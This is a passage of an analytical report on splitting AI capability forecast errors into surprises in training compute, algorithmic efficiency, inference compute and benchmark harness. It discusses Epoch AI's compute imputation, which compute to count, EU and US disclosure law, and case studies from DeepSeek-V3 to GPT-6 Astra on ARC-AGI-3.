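To test the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the data and estimated their compute from their scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. That is accurate enough to judge roughly how large a model is. But the method is circular when used to divide a forecast error between compute and capability per unit of compute, because it infers compute from capability scores.

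In the notation of the earlier equation, and ignoring measurement error, an imputed figure is

log(imputed C) = log C + log E − log(typical E)

where typical E is the efficiency of the models used to fit the curve. If the new model is twice as efficient as they are, its imputed compute is twice its actual compute. Anyone who then combines the score with the imputed compute to calculate efficiency will get the typical value back, however efficient the model really is.

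In one case from the earlier worked example, the model used 10^25.8 FLOP and scored 168. Compute actually contributed −2 points to the 8-point surprise, and efficiency contributed +10. Imputing compute from the score at the expected efficiency gives 10^26.8 FLOP, which attributes all 8 points to compute and none to efficiency. The method would give the same answer for any combination of compute and efficiency that produced a score of 168.

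Epoch AI's test on DeepSeek-V2 may be an example of this. The model used about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but imputation gave 4.6 × 10²⁴. Some of that gap may be ordinary fitting error, since the method also overestimated Qwen 2.5 72B by a factor of 1.9. But if DeepSeek-V2 was much more efficient than the other models, imputation would have hidden that efficiency by overestimating its compute.

Epoch AI's list includes several well-known closed models whose compute figures are imputed from their scores. Claude 3 Opus is listed at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6 × 10²⁵. The ratio between these figures reflects only the difference in the models' scores, so it doesn't establish that Anthropic more than doubled its compute. Both figures would be unchanged if Anthropic had kept compute constant and made its methods 2.25 times as efficient. Dario Amodei's remark that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a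 few tens of millions of dollars doesn't settle whether compute increased, because the range Epoch AI derived from a similar remark about Claude 3.7 Sonnet covers both figures.

There is some independent evidence about Claude 3 Opus's training compute. Epoch AI notes that it is known to be similar to GPT-4's, which Epoch estimates at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from second-hand reports about the chips and training time. An analyst could use that comparison to judge Claude 3 Opus's efficiency roughly, but the imputed figure of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP adds nothing to that judgement.

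The estimates also depend on the choice of reference models. Algorithms improve over time, so Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models, because better algorithms would have made its compute look larger than it was. It also excluded reasoning models, whose scores depend partly on the compute they use while answering.

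Epoch AI warns that analyses of the relationship between benchmarks and compute should exclude imputed figures, and its database has a field for filtering them out. The filter may not catch every estimate that benchmark scores have influenced. The entry for Claude Opus 4 starts from the likely compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scales it up. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which implied 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI raised this to 10²⁵ because the model outperformed Inflection-2 and so had probably used at least as much compute. This guess is reasonable, but it rules out the possibility that Inflection had learned to get better results from less compute.

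An imputed compute figure is best treated as an estimate of effective compute, in units set by the reference models. It can help identify models that may exceed a legal threshold, but an analyst with no other evidence about training compute should not use it to split the forecast error into surprise about compute investment and surprise about capability per unit of compute.

### Which compute belongs to a model

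Even with complete records, analysts would have to decide which compute to count. Besides pre-training, a modern model may depend on reinforcement learning, text generated by other models, a stronger "teacher" model, and failed experiments.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces the ones that score well. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains on only one attempt in ten, it uses about 20 operations per parameter on generation for every six on training. An estimate that counts only six operations per parameter for each training token would miss more than three quarters of the compute.

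Synthetic data, meaning training text produced by a model, raises the same problem. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate all 100, because the developer needed them all to find the best. The guidelines exclude publicly accessible synthetic data, which a developer may not be able to tell from other public text.

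In distillation, a smaller or newer model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. The developer may have used far more compute to train the teacher than to train the student, but the guidelines exclude the teacher's training. They also exclude the training of reward models (which score another model's answers), safety tests, failed experiments with synthetic data, and research that helped only through what people learned from it.

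Distillation can make it unclear which compute to count toward a model, as with DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning by distilling from a model in the R1 series, and reports only 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training, less than 0.2 per cent of the total. But R1 was built on V3, so Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts the two as one model. An analyst who leaves out the compute used for R1 will credit V3's methods with a gain that came partly from that compute.

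The next table uses invented numbers to show how the boundary affects the division. As in the worked example, the forecaster expected 10²⁶ FLOP and the model scores 168. The forecaster was thinking only of pre-training. Each row adds one kind of compute to the row above.

| Compute included | Total FLOP | Compute surprise | Efficiency surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 0 | +8.0 |
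| And reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | +1.8 | +6.2 |
| And generating private synthetic data | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | +3.0 | +5.0 |
| And training the teacher | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | +7.0 | +1.0 |
| And failed runs and experiments | 10 × 10²⁶ | +10.0 | −2.0 |

The same model looks like a triumph of method in the first row and slightly disappointing in the last. Most of this change comes from comparing a broad total with a narrow forecast. If k is the ratio of the broad total to pre-training compute, moving both the forecast and the outcome to the broad boundary changes the efficiency surprise by

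−b(log k − expected log k)

In the last row, k is 10. A forecaster who expected total compute to be ten times pre-training compute would have forecast 10²⁷ FLOP on the broad boundary, and would again find no compute surprise and an efficiency surprise of 8 points. The boundary therefore affects the result only when the compute used beyond pre-training differs from what the forecaster expected.

Compute totals for the models used to fit the scaling curve must count the same training stages as the total for the new model, but published comparisons often mix different stages. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses the six-times rule to compare that model with others. Its compute total for its own model includes pre-training, distillation and fine-tuning on examples, but not reinforcement learning. For MiniCPM5 2B, the main figure covers only a later stage of training,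 on 1 trillion tokens, and an arrow marks the earlier pre-training that it leaves out. *Limite 1B* discloses these differences, but a reader who used only the plotted points would conclude that MiniCPM5 2B was far more efficient than it was.

The best boundary depends on the question. To find out whether a company invested more than expected, an analyst should count all compute, including failed runs. A narrower total, covering pre-training and later training of the same model, is better for predicting what another run of a given size will achieve. Distillation needs separate treatment in either case. If one teacher trains five students, adding the teacher's full compute to each student's total counts it five times, but leaving it out makes the students' results look achievable without a teacher. It is safest to report the student's compute and the teacher's side by side.

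### What outsiders know about the closed models of 2026

Outsiders have very little information about the training compute of closed models released in 2026. Epoch AI's list has no entry for any model released that year, and its figures for closed models from 2025 are often weak. It estimates that Claude Opus 4 used 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but labels the estimate speculative, a category for which its guide gives a 90 per cent interval of a factor of 31 in either direction. That is 15 points each way on an index with 10 points per tenfold increase in compute. For o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI says only that training probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. Published estimates for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of about 60, and newer closed models such as Claude Mythos Preview are no easier to assess.

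A public parameter count is not enough to estimate training compute if the number of training tokens is unknown. To place Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models on its chart, *Limite 1B* had to assume that they were trained on the 36 trillion tokens reported for the previous generation, Qwen3. If Alibaba used twice as many tokens, the models' training compute was twice the estimate.

One way to fill the gap, though a risky one, is to extend the trend. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that the largest training runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model Epoch estimated at over 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch lists it at 4.6 × 10²⁶. At the projected growth rate, the largest run would reach about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by early 2026.

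Such a figure is reasonable as a forecast, but using it to estimate how much compute a particular developer used creates a second circularity. Extending the trend assumes that the model's compute was typical and so hides any compute surprise, just as imputing compute from scores hides any efficiency surprise by assuming typical efficiency. This matters for 2026 because Anson Ho's essay, discussed earlier, suggests that training compute grew little in the preceding year. If he is right, an analyst who relied on the trend would overestimate compute and attribute gains from better methods to more compute.

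Evidence about a developer's chips can help by setting an upper limit on the compute used in the final training run. But developers also use large data centres to serve customers and run experiments, so the run may have used far less compute than that limit.

### What the law makes developers record

EU law requires developers to produce the compute estimates that forecasters lack. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, and must state the estimated compute and how it was calculated (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*).

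Under the Commission's guidelines, providers may use either the six-times rule or a hardware calculation if the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent and they document their assumptions. All operations count equally, whatever their number format. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An amending regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed some of the Act's other requirements, but not the duties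 for general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

The Commission should therefore end up with much better compute estimates than any outsider. The public may not see them, because the guidelines commit it to protecting confidential business information and trade secrets. Providers must publish a summary of the content they trained on, but this covers the data, not the number of operations.

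California and New York use compute mainly to decide which models their laws cover. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total counted toward it includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The EU also counts the generation of private synthetic data, so the same model can have a different total under each law. On a plain reading, the invented model in the table above would have 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in California and 2.0 × 10²⁶ in the EU.

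New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety protocols (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), but these need not reveal a model's training compute. The version signed in December 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model (A&O Shearman, *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). Lawmakers then amended the Act to follow California's definition of a covered model (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

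When a developer acknowledges that one of these state laws covers its model, it reveals that training took more than 10²⁶ operations. That is a weak lower bound for a leading 2026 model, since Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 was already more than four times as high in early 2025.

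## Compute used when the model answers

Training compute alone would not explain the scores of models that reason at length, even if it were known exactly. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did far better on common mathematics and science benchmarks than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Epoch AI thinks that the extra training behind early reasoning models most likely added less than 20 per cent to their training compute. On an index where a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, that accounts for less than one point, so a split based on training compute would attribute nearly all of the improvement to efficiency. But o1 also uses far more compute per question, because it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so part of the apparent efficiency surprise comes from compute used after training.

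### Adding inference compute to the equation

Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses to carry out a task. For a model that generates text, it is roughly

inference compute = operations per token × tokens per attempt × number of attempts

where the operations per token are about twice the number of active parameters. The earlier equation then becomes

y = a + b(log C + log E) + h log I + s + e

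Here I is the inference compute per task, relative to a reference amount, and h is the number of points that a tenfold increase in I adds. The term s is the effect of the harness, the software that passes tasks to the model, controls its memory and access to tools, and collects its answers. The inference surprise is h(log I − expected log I).

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord cites estimates by Jones (2021) and Epoch AI that a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute raises capability about as much as a 100-fold increase in training compute. Under these estimates, h is roughly two thirds of b.

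In the earlier worked example, the model trained with 10^25.8 FLOP had a compute surprise of −2 points and an efficiency surprise of +10. Suppose the testers let the model use ten times as much inference compute as the forecaster had assumed. With b at 10 and h at 6.7, inference accounts for 6.7 of those 10 points and efficiency for the other 3.3.

The value of h varies between models and benchmarks. Ord finds that 100 times as much inference compute often raises a score from about 20 to 80 per cent on benchmarks that need a lot of reasoning, but some models level off sooner or improve more slowly. Reasoning training also changes h, because it teaches a model to use a longer chain of thought. The terms therefore interact, and the order in which an analyst changes them can affect the split.

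A fair comparison keeps the inference compute and the harness the same for both models. Outsiders rarely know how many operations a closed model performs per token, so they have to use a substitute, such as token counts or cost per task. Token counts don't reflect the greater compute a large model uses per token. Cost per task partly corrects for this, but it also reflects profit margins and hardware prices. The number of attempts matters too, because a model can score higher with a thousand tries than with one. The best approach is to test each model at several settings and compare the curves of score against cost, since a single score may come from an unusually expensive setting.

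Larger tasks also need more compute, just as they take a person more hours. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* therefore proposes measuring a model's cost as a fraction of what a human would cost for the same task. If a new model can complete tasks twice as long for twice the money, that fraction has not changed, and the gain did not come from spending more per unit of work. The essay suggests that most progress in 2025 was probably of this type, though its charts use invented data. This adjustment matters most for measures based on task length, because an analyst can compare costs directly on a benchmark with fixed tasks.

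### What reasoning training is worth

To measure the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training, Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and benchmark scores of earlier GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was about 9-fold. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1-fold (no gain) to 100-fold, with a central value of about 10.

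Results for Anthropic's Claude models were similar, assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Because users can turn off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking, Epoch AI could look for the effect of training alone, and it concluded that training and longer thinking contributed about equally.

The gain of 10 may be too low. The earlier GPT models improved through better pre-training methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve overstates the effect of compute and therefore understates how much more would have been needed to match o1. The gain also depends on the task. About 10 per cent of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and most of the others improved by more than 5 percentage points. Mathematics improved a lot, while creative writing and guessing where a photograph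 was taken barely did. A capability index with many mathematics tests will therefore show a larger surprise than one with few.

The main difficulty for a forecaster is that this gain combines E and I. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking off, and turning it on multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. According to the conversion rate Ord cites, using 30 times as much inference compute helps nearly as much as using ten times the training compute. The extra inference compute would then account for almost the whole gain, although both figures are too rough to rule out a substantial contribution from training.

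### Ord's argument that longer reasoning did most of the work

Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), used the same Claude data to compare the models at equal length. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it used, drew a line through them, and read off what the reasoning model would have scored with only as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet used. The difference between that score and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actual score is the gain from training, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer reasoning.

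| Benchmark | Gain from training at equal length (percentage points) | Gain from longer reasoning (percentage points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, a harder mathematics test | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH Level 5, the reasoning was up to 30 times as long, so each answer cost about 30 times as much. Ord acknowledges that a straight line cannot be right near 0 or 100 per cent, but he also found that training had the smaller share when he used S-shaped curves. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from a better base model than he assumed, the true gain from reasoning training would be even smaller.

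These shares depend on counting the gain from training first. The opposite order would start by giving the older model 30 times as many tokens, a test that Ord does not report. If the older model gained nothing from them, this order would credit training with the whole 34-point improvement on MATH Level 5. Averaging the two orders would then give training 20 points and longer reasoning 14, reversing Ord's conclusion about which mattered more. His point about cost would still hold, because users pay for the extra tokens every time the model answers.

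In his other essay, Ord considers what further reinforcement learning would achieve. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. Accuracy rose from about 20 to 80 per cent with 100 times as much inference compute, but only from about 33 to 66 per cent with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. At the rate for reinforcement learning, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much of it.

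Early reasoning models used so little reinforcement learning that developers could scale it up tenfold without adding much to total training compute. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, as xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concludes that most further gains will have to come from longer reasoning, which raises the cost of each use.

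### How long the extra cost lasts

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make use of longer outputs, but argues that the extra cost soon falls. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 could match that score with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold, a rate of roughly fivefold a year.

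Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At that pace, a 30-fold increase in cost would be offset in about a year and a half to two years. The decline could slow, because very small models may never be reliable at long tasks. It may also look faster on benchmarks than in real work, because small models trained on a larger model's outputs do disproportionately well on tests.

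Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts, so Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. In other experiments, though at much smaller scale, one reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as fast with compute as another. OpenAI had little reason to make its early reinforcement learning efficient while it made up so little of the total cost.

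The two positions are compatible if one is about the first model to reach a score and the other about later models that match it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found both patterns in a large collection of benchmark prices. The price of a given score fell very fast, but much of the progress at the frontier depended on more expensive models. Forecasters predicting the best score at release should therefore allow for unusually high spending per question. To predict when a capability will be cheap enough for wide use, they also need to account for the later decline in cost.

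### o3 with 6 attempts and with 1,024

In December 2024, ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs reasoning benchmarks, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. Each task is a visual puzzle whose rule the solver has to work out from a few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for the same 100 private tasks at two levels of compute.

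| Attempts per task | Total tokens | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33.5 million | $26 | 75.7% |
| 1,024 | 5.7 billion | $4,560 | 87.5% |

Dividing the tokens by the number of attempts gives about 56,000 per attempt in both rows. The model therefore used the extra compute to make more attempts, not to reason for longer in each one. The model and the tasks were the same in both tests, so the 11.8-point difference comes from inference compute, apart from chance variation.

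When compute increased 172-fold, o3's score rose by only 5.3 points for each tenfold increase, partly because o3 was already near the top of the scale. But even in log-odds, which correct for that, the improvement per tenfold increase was only about a quarter of what Ord considers typical. A forecaster should not assume that more attempts help as much as longer reasoning.

The comparison with earlier models is harder to interpret. GPT-4o had scored 5 per cent, and ARC Prize argued that no amount of extra compute would have brought GPT-4 to o3's level. That may be true, but the roughly 70-point gain combines a better method, practice on similar puzzles and heavy use of compute at inference, in unknown proportions. Even the lower-compute test used 335,000 tokens per task. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75 per cent of the benchmark's public training set, and ARC Prize had not tested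 a version without that training.

The costs are also less stable than the token counts. ARC Prize has repriced these runs twice as OpenAI published prices for related models, although the computation had not changed. ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 per task. At the prices in the table, o3 cost about five times as much as a human in one test and about 900 times as much in the other.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one scored in December. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI, and it had less inference compute available. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41 per cent at low reasoning effort and 53 per cent at medium, where seven missing answers are counted as wrong. A forecaster who used the December scores to predict what customers would get in April would have been far too optimistic.

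### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

The o3 scores differed because of compute. But in September 2026, ARC Prize published two very different scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, and the higher one came from the cheaper run. Both scores were on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number human players needed.

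ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed.

| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Total cost: Standard | Total cost: Provider Adapter |
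|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

At maximum effort, changing the harness added 36 points and cut the cost by a third. The model was the same, so neither training compute nor new training methods can explain the gain. Extra inference compute is also an unlikely explanation, because the cost fell. The gain is part of s in the equation.

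The table also shows that the effort setting is a poor measure of inference compute. In the Standard harness, the model scored far higher at maximum effort than at low effort and cost almost a third less, perhaps because it wasted fewer moves once it had understood a game. Scores also do not rise steadily with the setting, since the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort.

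OpenAI had found the same problem with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a better score, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra later showed an even larger effect.

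Much of the press coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, a jump of 92 points. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by the technology news site TNW, points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, with Sol's from the Standard one, and that TNW had made the same mistaken comparison. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol. That is still a very large improvement, but about 40 per cent of the reported jump came from changing the test conditions.

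The right harness depends on what the forecaster predicted. If the forecast was based on earlier Standard scores, 62.7 per cent is the fair result to compare it with. If the forecast was about what OpenAI's products can do, the Provider Adapter is a better match because it is closer to how people use them, but the earlier model then needs to be tested with the same features. Otherwise the analyst will credit the new model with a gain that the old one could also have had.

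### Cost per task in late 2026

By November, scores in the Provider Adapter harness had almost no room to rise, so the remaining progress was in cost. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent for about $4,100, according to ARC Prize results relayed by the newsletter thezvi. At the same maximum effort, its predecessor had scored 98.6 per cent for $17,332, so the cost fell 4.2-fold in under three months. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also cut Astra's standard token prices by 20 per cent. That explains a factor of 1.25, which leaves a factor of about 3.4 to be explained by using fewer tokens or a cheaper mix of them. The saving was much smaller in the Standard harness, where the new model scored 70.3 per cent for $24,200.

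Comparisons between companies need more care. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step assignments, at about 5 per cent of the cost per task. But IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" setting and compared it with Fable at its maximum. Fable's score also covered only 113 of the 122 tasks, because the leaderboard excluded nine that used a fallback model.

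The effort setting can change a model's ranking as well as its cost. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, Fable 5.2 led at maximum effort, but thezvi reports that the leading models tied at 62 when Fable ran at "xhigh". In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had found that GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the same index at about 40 per cent of the cost per task. This result is better evidence about Astra's running costs than its token price, which was 2.5 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it does not show how much compute either company used.

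A comparison between two models from one developer avoids some of these problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. Allowing for the price cut and assuming a similar mix of input and output, the new model's token use per task must have fallen by a factor of at least 2.4. If each token took about as much compute as before, a forecaster who had expected no change in inference compute should record a negative inference surprise. On the invented index, that surprise would be about −2.5 points, and the efficiency surprise would be larger by the same amount than one calculated from the score alone.

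## Four releases examined

Forecasters rarely write down separate expectations for compute and efficiency before a model comes out, so for the releases below, an analyst has to reconstruct both from past trends and what people said at the time. Unless otherwise noted, points refer to the invented index used earlier, on which a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

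The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, in January 2025. Within days of R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent. Many people concluded that DeepSeek had matched the leading American models for about $6 million, and that the industry would need fewer chips than investors had assumed. More than a year later, The Indian Express' *DeepSeek unveils new, low-cost V4 AI models* still described the episode as showing that an open model could compete with OpenAI's and Google's while using far fewer resources.

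Much of the reaction compared this figure, which covers a single training run, with American companies' total spending. Bank of America called it misleading for that reason, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which cost around $1 billion. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. If so, DeepSeek as a company was not short of compute.

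Amodei's main argument concerns the cost of the single run. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for "a few $10M's" in early 2024, so by the end of that year he would have expected an equally good model to cost three to four times less. He also judged V3 to be weaker than Sonnet by about a factor of two on the scaling curve. Together, the two factors would make a model like V3 about eight times cheaper to train than Sonnet, and he concluded that V3 was at best on trend.

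Amodei's own dates give a smaller number. He put V3 close to American models 7 to 10 months older, and if costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of only 2.2 to 3.2 in that time. After applying his factor of two for quality, we would expect V3 to cost 4.5 to 6.3 times less than Sonnet. Anthropic has not published Sonnet's exact cost, and estimates of the yearly fall differ widely, so the table repeats the calculation for several values of each. It uses DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million, a gap of 8.5 months and the same factor of two for quality.

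| Assumed yearly fall in cost | Expected cost advantage of V3 | Efficiency surprise if Sonnet cost $20 million | If $30 million | If $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.4 times | −0.8 points | +0.9 | +3.1 |
| 4-fold (Amodei) | 5.3 times | −1.7 points | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| 10-fold | 10.2 times | −4.5 points | −2.8 | −0.6 |

The rate of 3 is Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, and the rate of 10 is Anson Ho's later judgement. Both apply to operations rather than dollars, so using them here assumes that the two companies paid about the same for each operation.

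Amodei's claim holds up reasonably well. His "at best" is too strong, because V3 was slightly ahead of his fourfold trend if Sonnet cost more than about $30 million, but no entry in the table is close to a breakthrough. The weakest input is the factor of two for quality. Amodei called it generous to DeepSeek but offered no measurement to support it, and he runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was defending export controls on chips. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, the middle entry rises from 0 to +3 points.

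Comparing V3 with GPT-4 avoids relying on Anthropic's private figures. V3 used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as calculated earlier, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵, or 6.4 times as much. GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3. If methods improved threefold a year, a developer should have been able to match GPT-4 with 6.8 times less compute by then, or 11 times less if they improved fourfold a year. V3 is probably better than GPT-4, since Amodei placed it close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which outscores GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks. V3's efficiency gain was therefore probably larger than 6.4-fold, which again puts it near the trend or somewhat above it.

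The size of the surprise depends mostly on the baseline. Someone who assumed that any model of this class needed as much compute as GPT-4 would have a compute surprise of −8 points and an efficiency surprise of at least +8. Someone who expected methods to keep improving at the usual rate would have an efficiency surprise of a few points in either direction. The split is fairly reliable by the standards of this field, because DeepSeek published its parameters, tokens and chip-hours. Outsiders can verify the model's size but, as Amodei notes, not the number of tokens. Most of the remaining doubt is about the usual rate of improvement, which better information about DeepSeek would not resolve.

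R1 needs a different explanation. It is V3 with an added stage of reinforcement learning, which Amodei thought was probably very cheap. OpenAI had already shown with o1 what such training could do, and developers were still spending so little on it that raising the budget from $0.1 million to $1 million brought large gains. Amodei called this a temporary "crossover point", at which several companies could build a good reasoning model if they started from a strong pre-trained one.

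The surprising jump in capability from reasoning training therefore came with o1, and R1 was evidence of how fast a competitor could follow. Nvidia's shares fell after R1's release, about a month after DeepSeek had published V3 and its training cost, so the fall is a poor measure of how far V3's efficiency exceeded expectations. Amodei suspected that R1 drew so much attention partly because users could read its chain of thought, unlike o1's.

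### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained each whole-numbered GPT model with roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have used about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Many people expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

The next large model was GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Epoch AI thinks it was probably an attempt at GPT-5 that OpenAI released under a more modest name. On the old pattern, a model half a generation after GPT-4 would use about ten times its compute. Many users found the improvement disappointing for such a large and expensive model, and smaller reasoning models beat it at mathematics. GPT-5 followed in August and was clearly better, yet Epoch thinks OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute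 than GPT-4.5. No earlier GPT model had used less compute than its predecessor.

Epoch gives no figure in FLOP for either model. According to Epoch, until late 2024 most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. The new reasoning methods then brought the roughly tenfold gain described earlier. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of ordinary post-training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new kind. The total cost falls from $202 million to $22 million.

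This explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch argues that the methods were hard to scale. Reinforcement learning requires running the model through many tasks, which is slower and more expensive with a large model, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and more good training tasks than it had. It was also under commercial pressure, since Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding. Epoch believes that OpenAI therefore scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

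*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts GPT-5 0.56 units above GPT-4.5, about a year's usual progress for the leading models, although the two releases were only about five months apart. A forecaster in February 2025 might have expected GPT-5 to complete the generation, with ten times GPT-4.5's compute and methods that kept improving at the usual rate. That forecaster would have predicted a gain of 0.57 units using the slope from Meta's Llama 2 family, or 0.46 using the Llama 3.1 slope. The table gives a rough split of the error, in the same units, for three possible values of GPT-5's compute.

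| GPT-5's compute relative to GPT-4.5's | Compute surprise (Llama 2 slope) | Efficiency surprise (Llama 2 slope) | Compute surprise (Llama 3.1 slope) | Efficiency surprise (Llama 3.1 slope) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | −0.46 | +0.45 | −0.28 | +0.38 |
| Half | −0.60 | +0.58 | −0.36 | +0.47 |
| A tenth | −0.92 | +0.91 | −0.56 | +0.66 |

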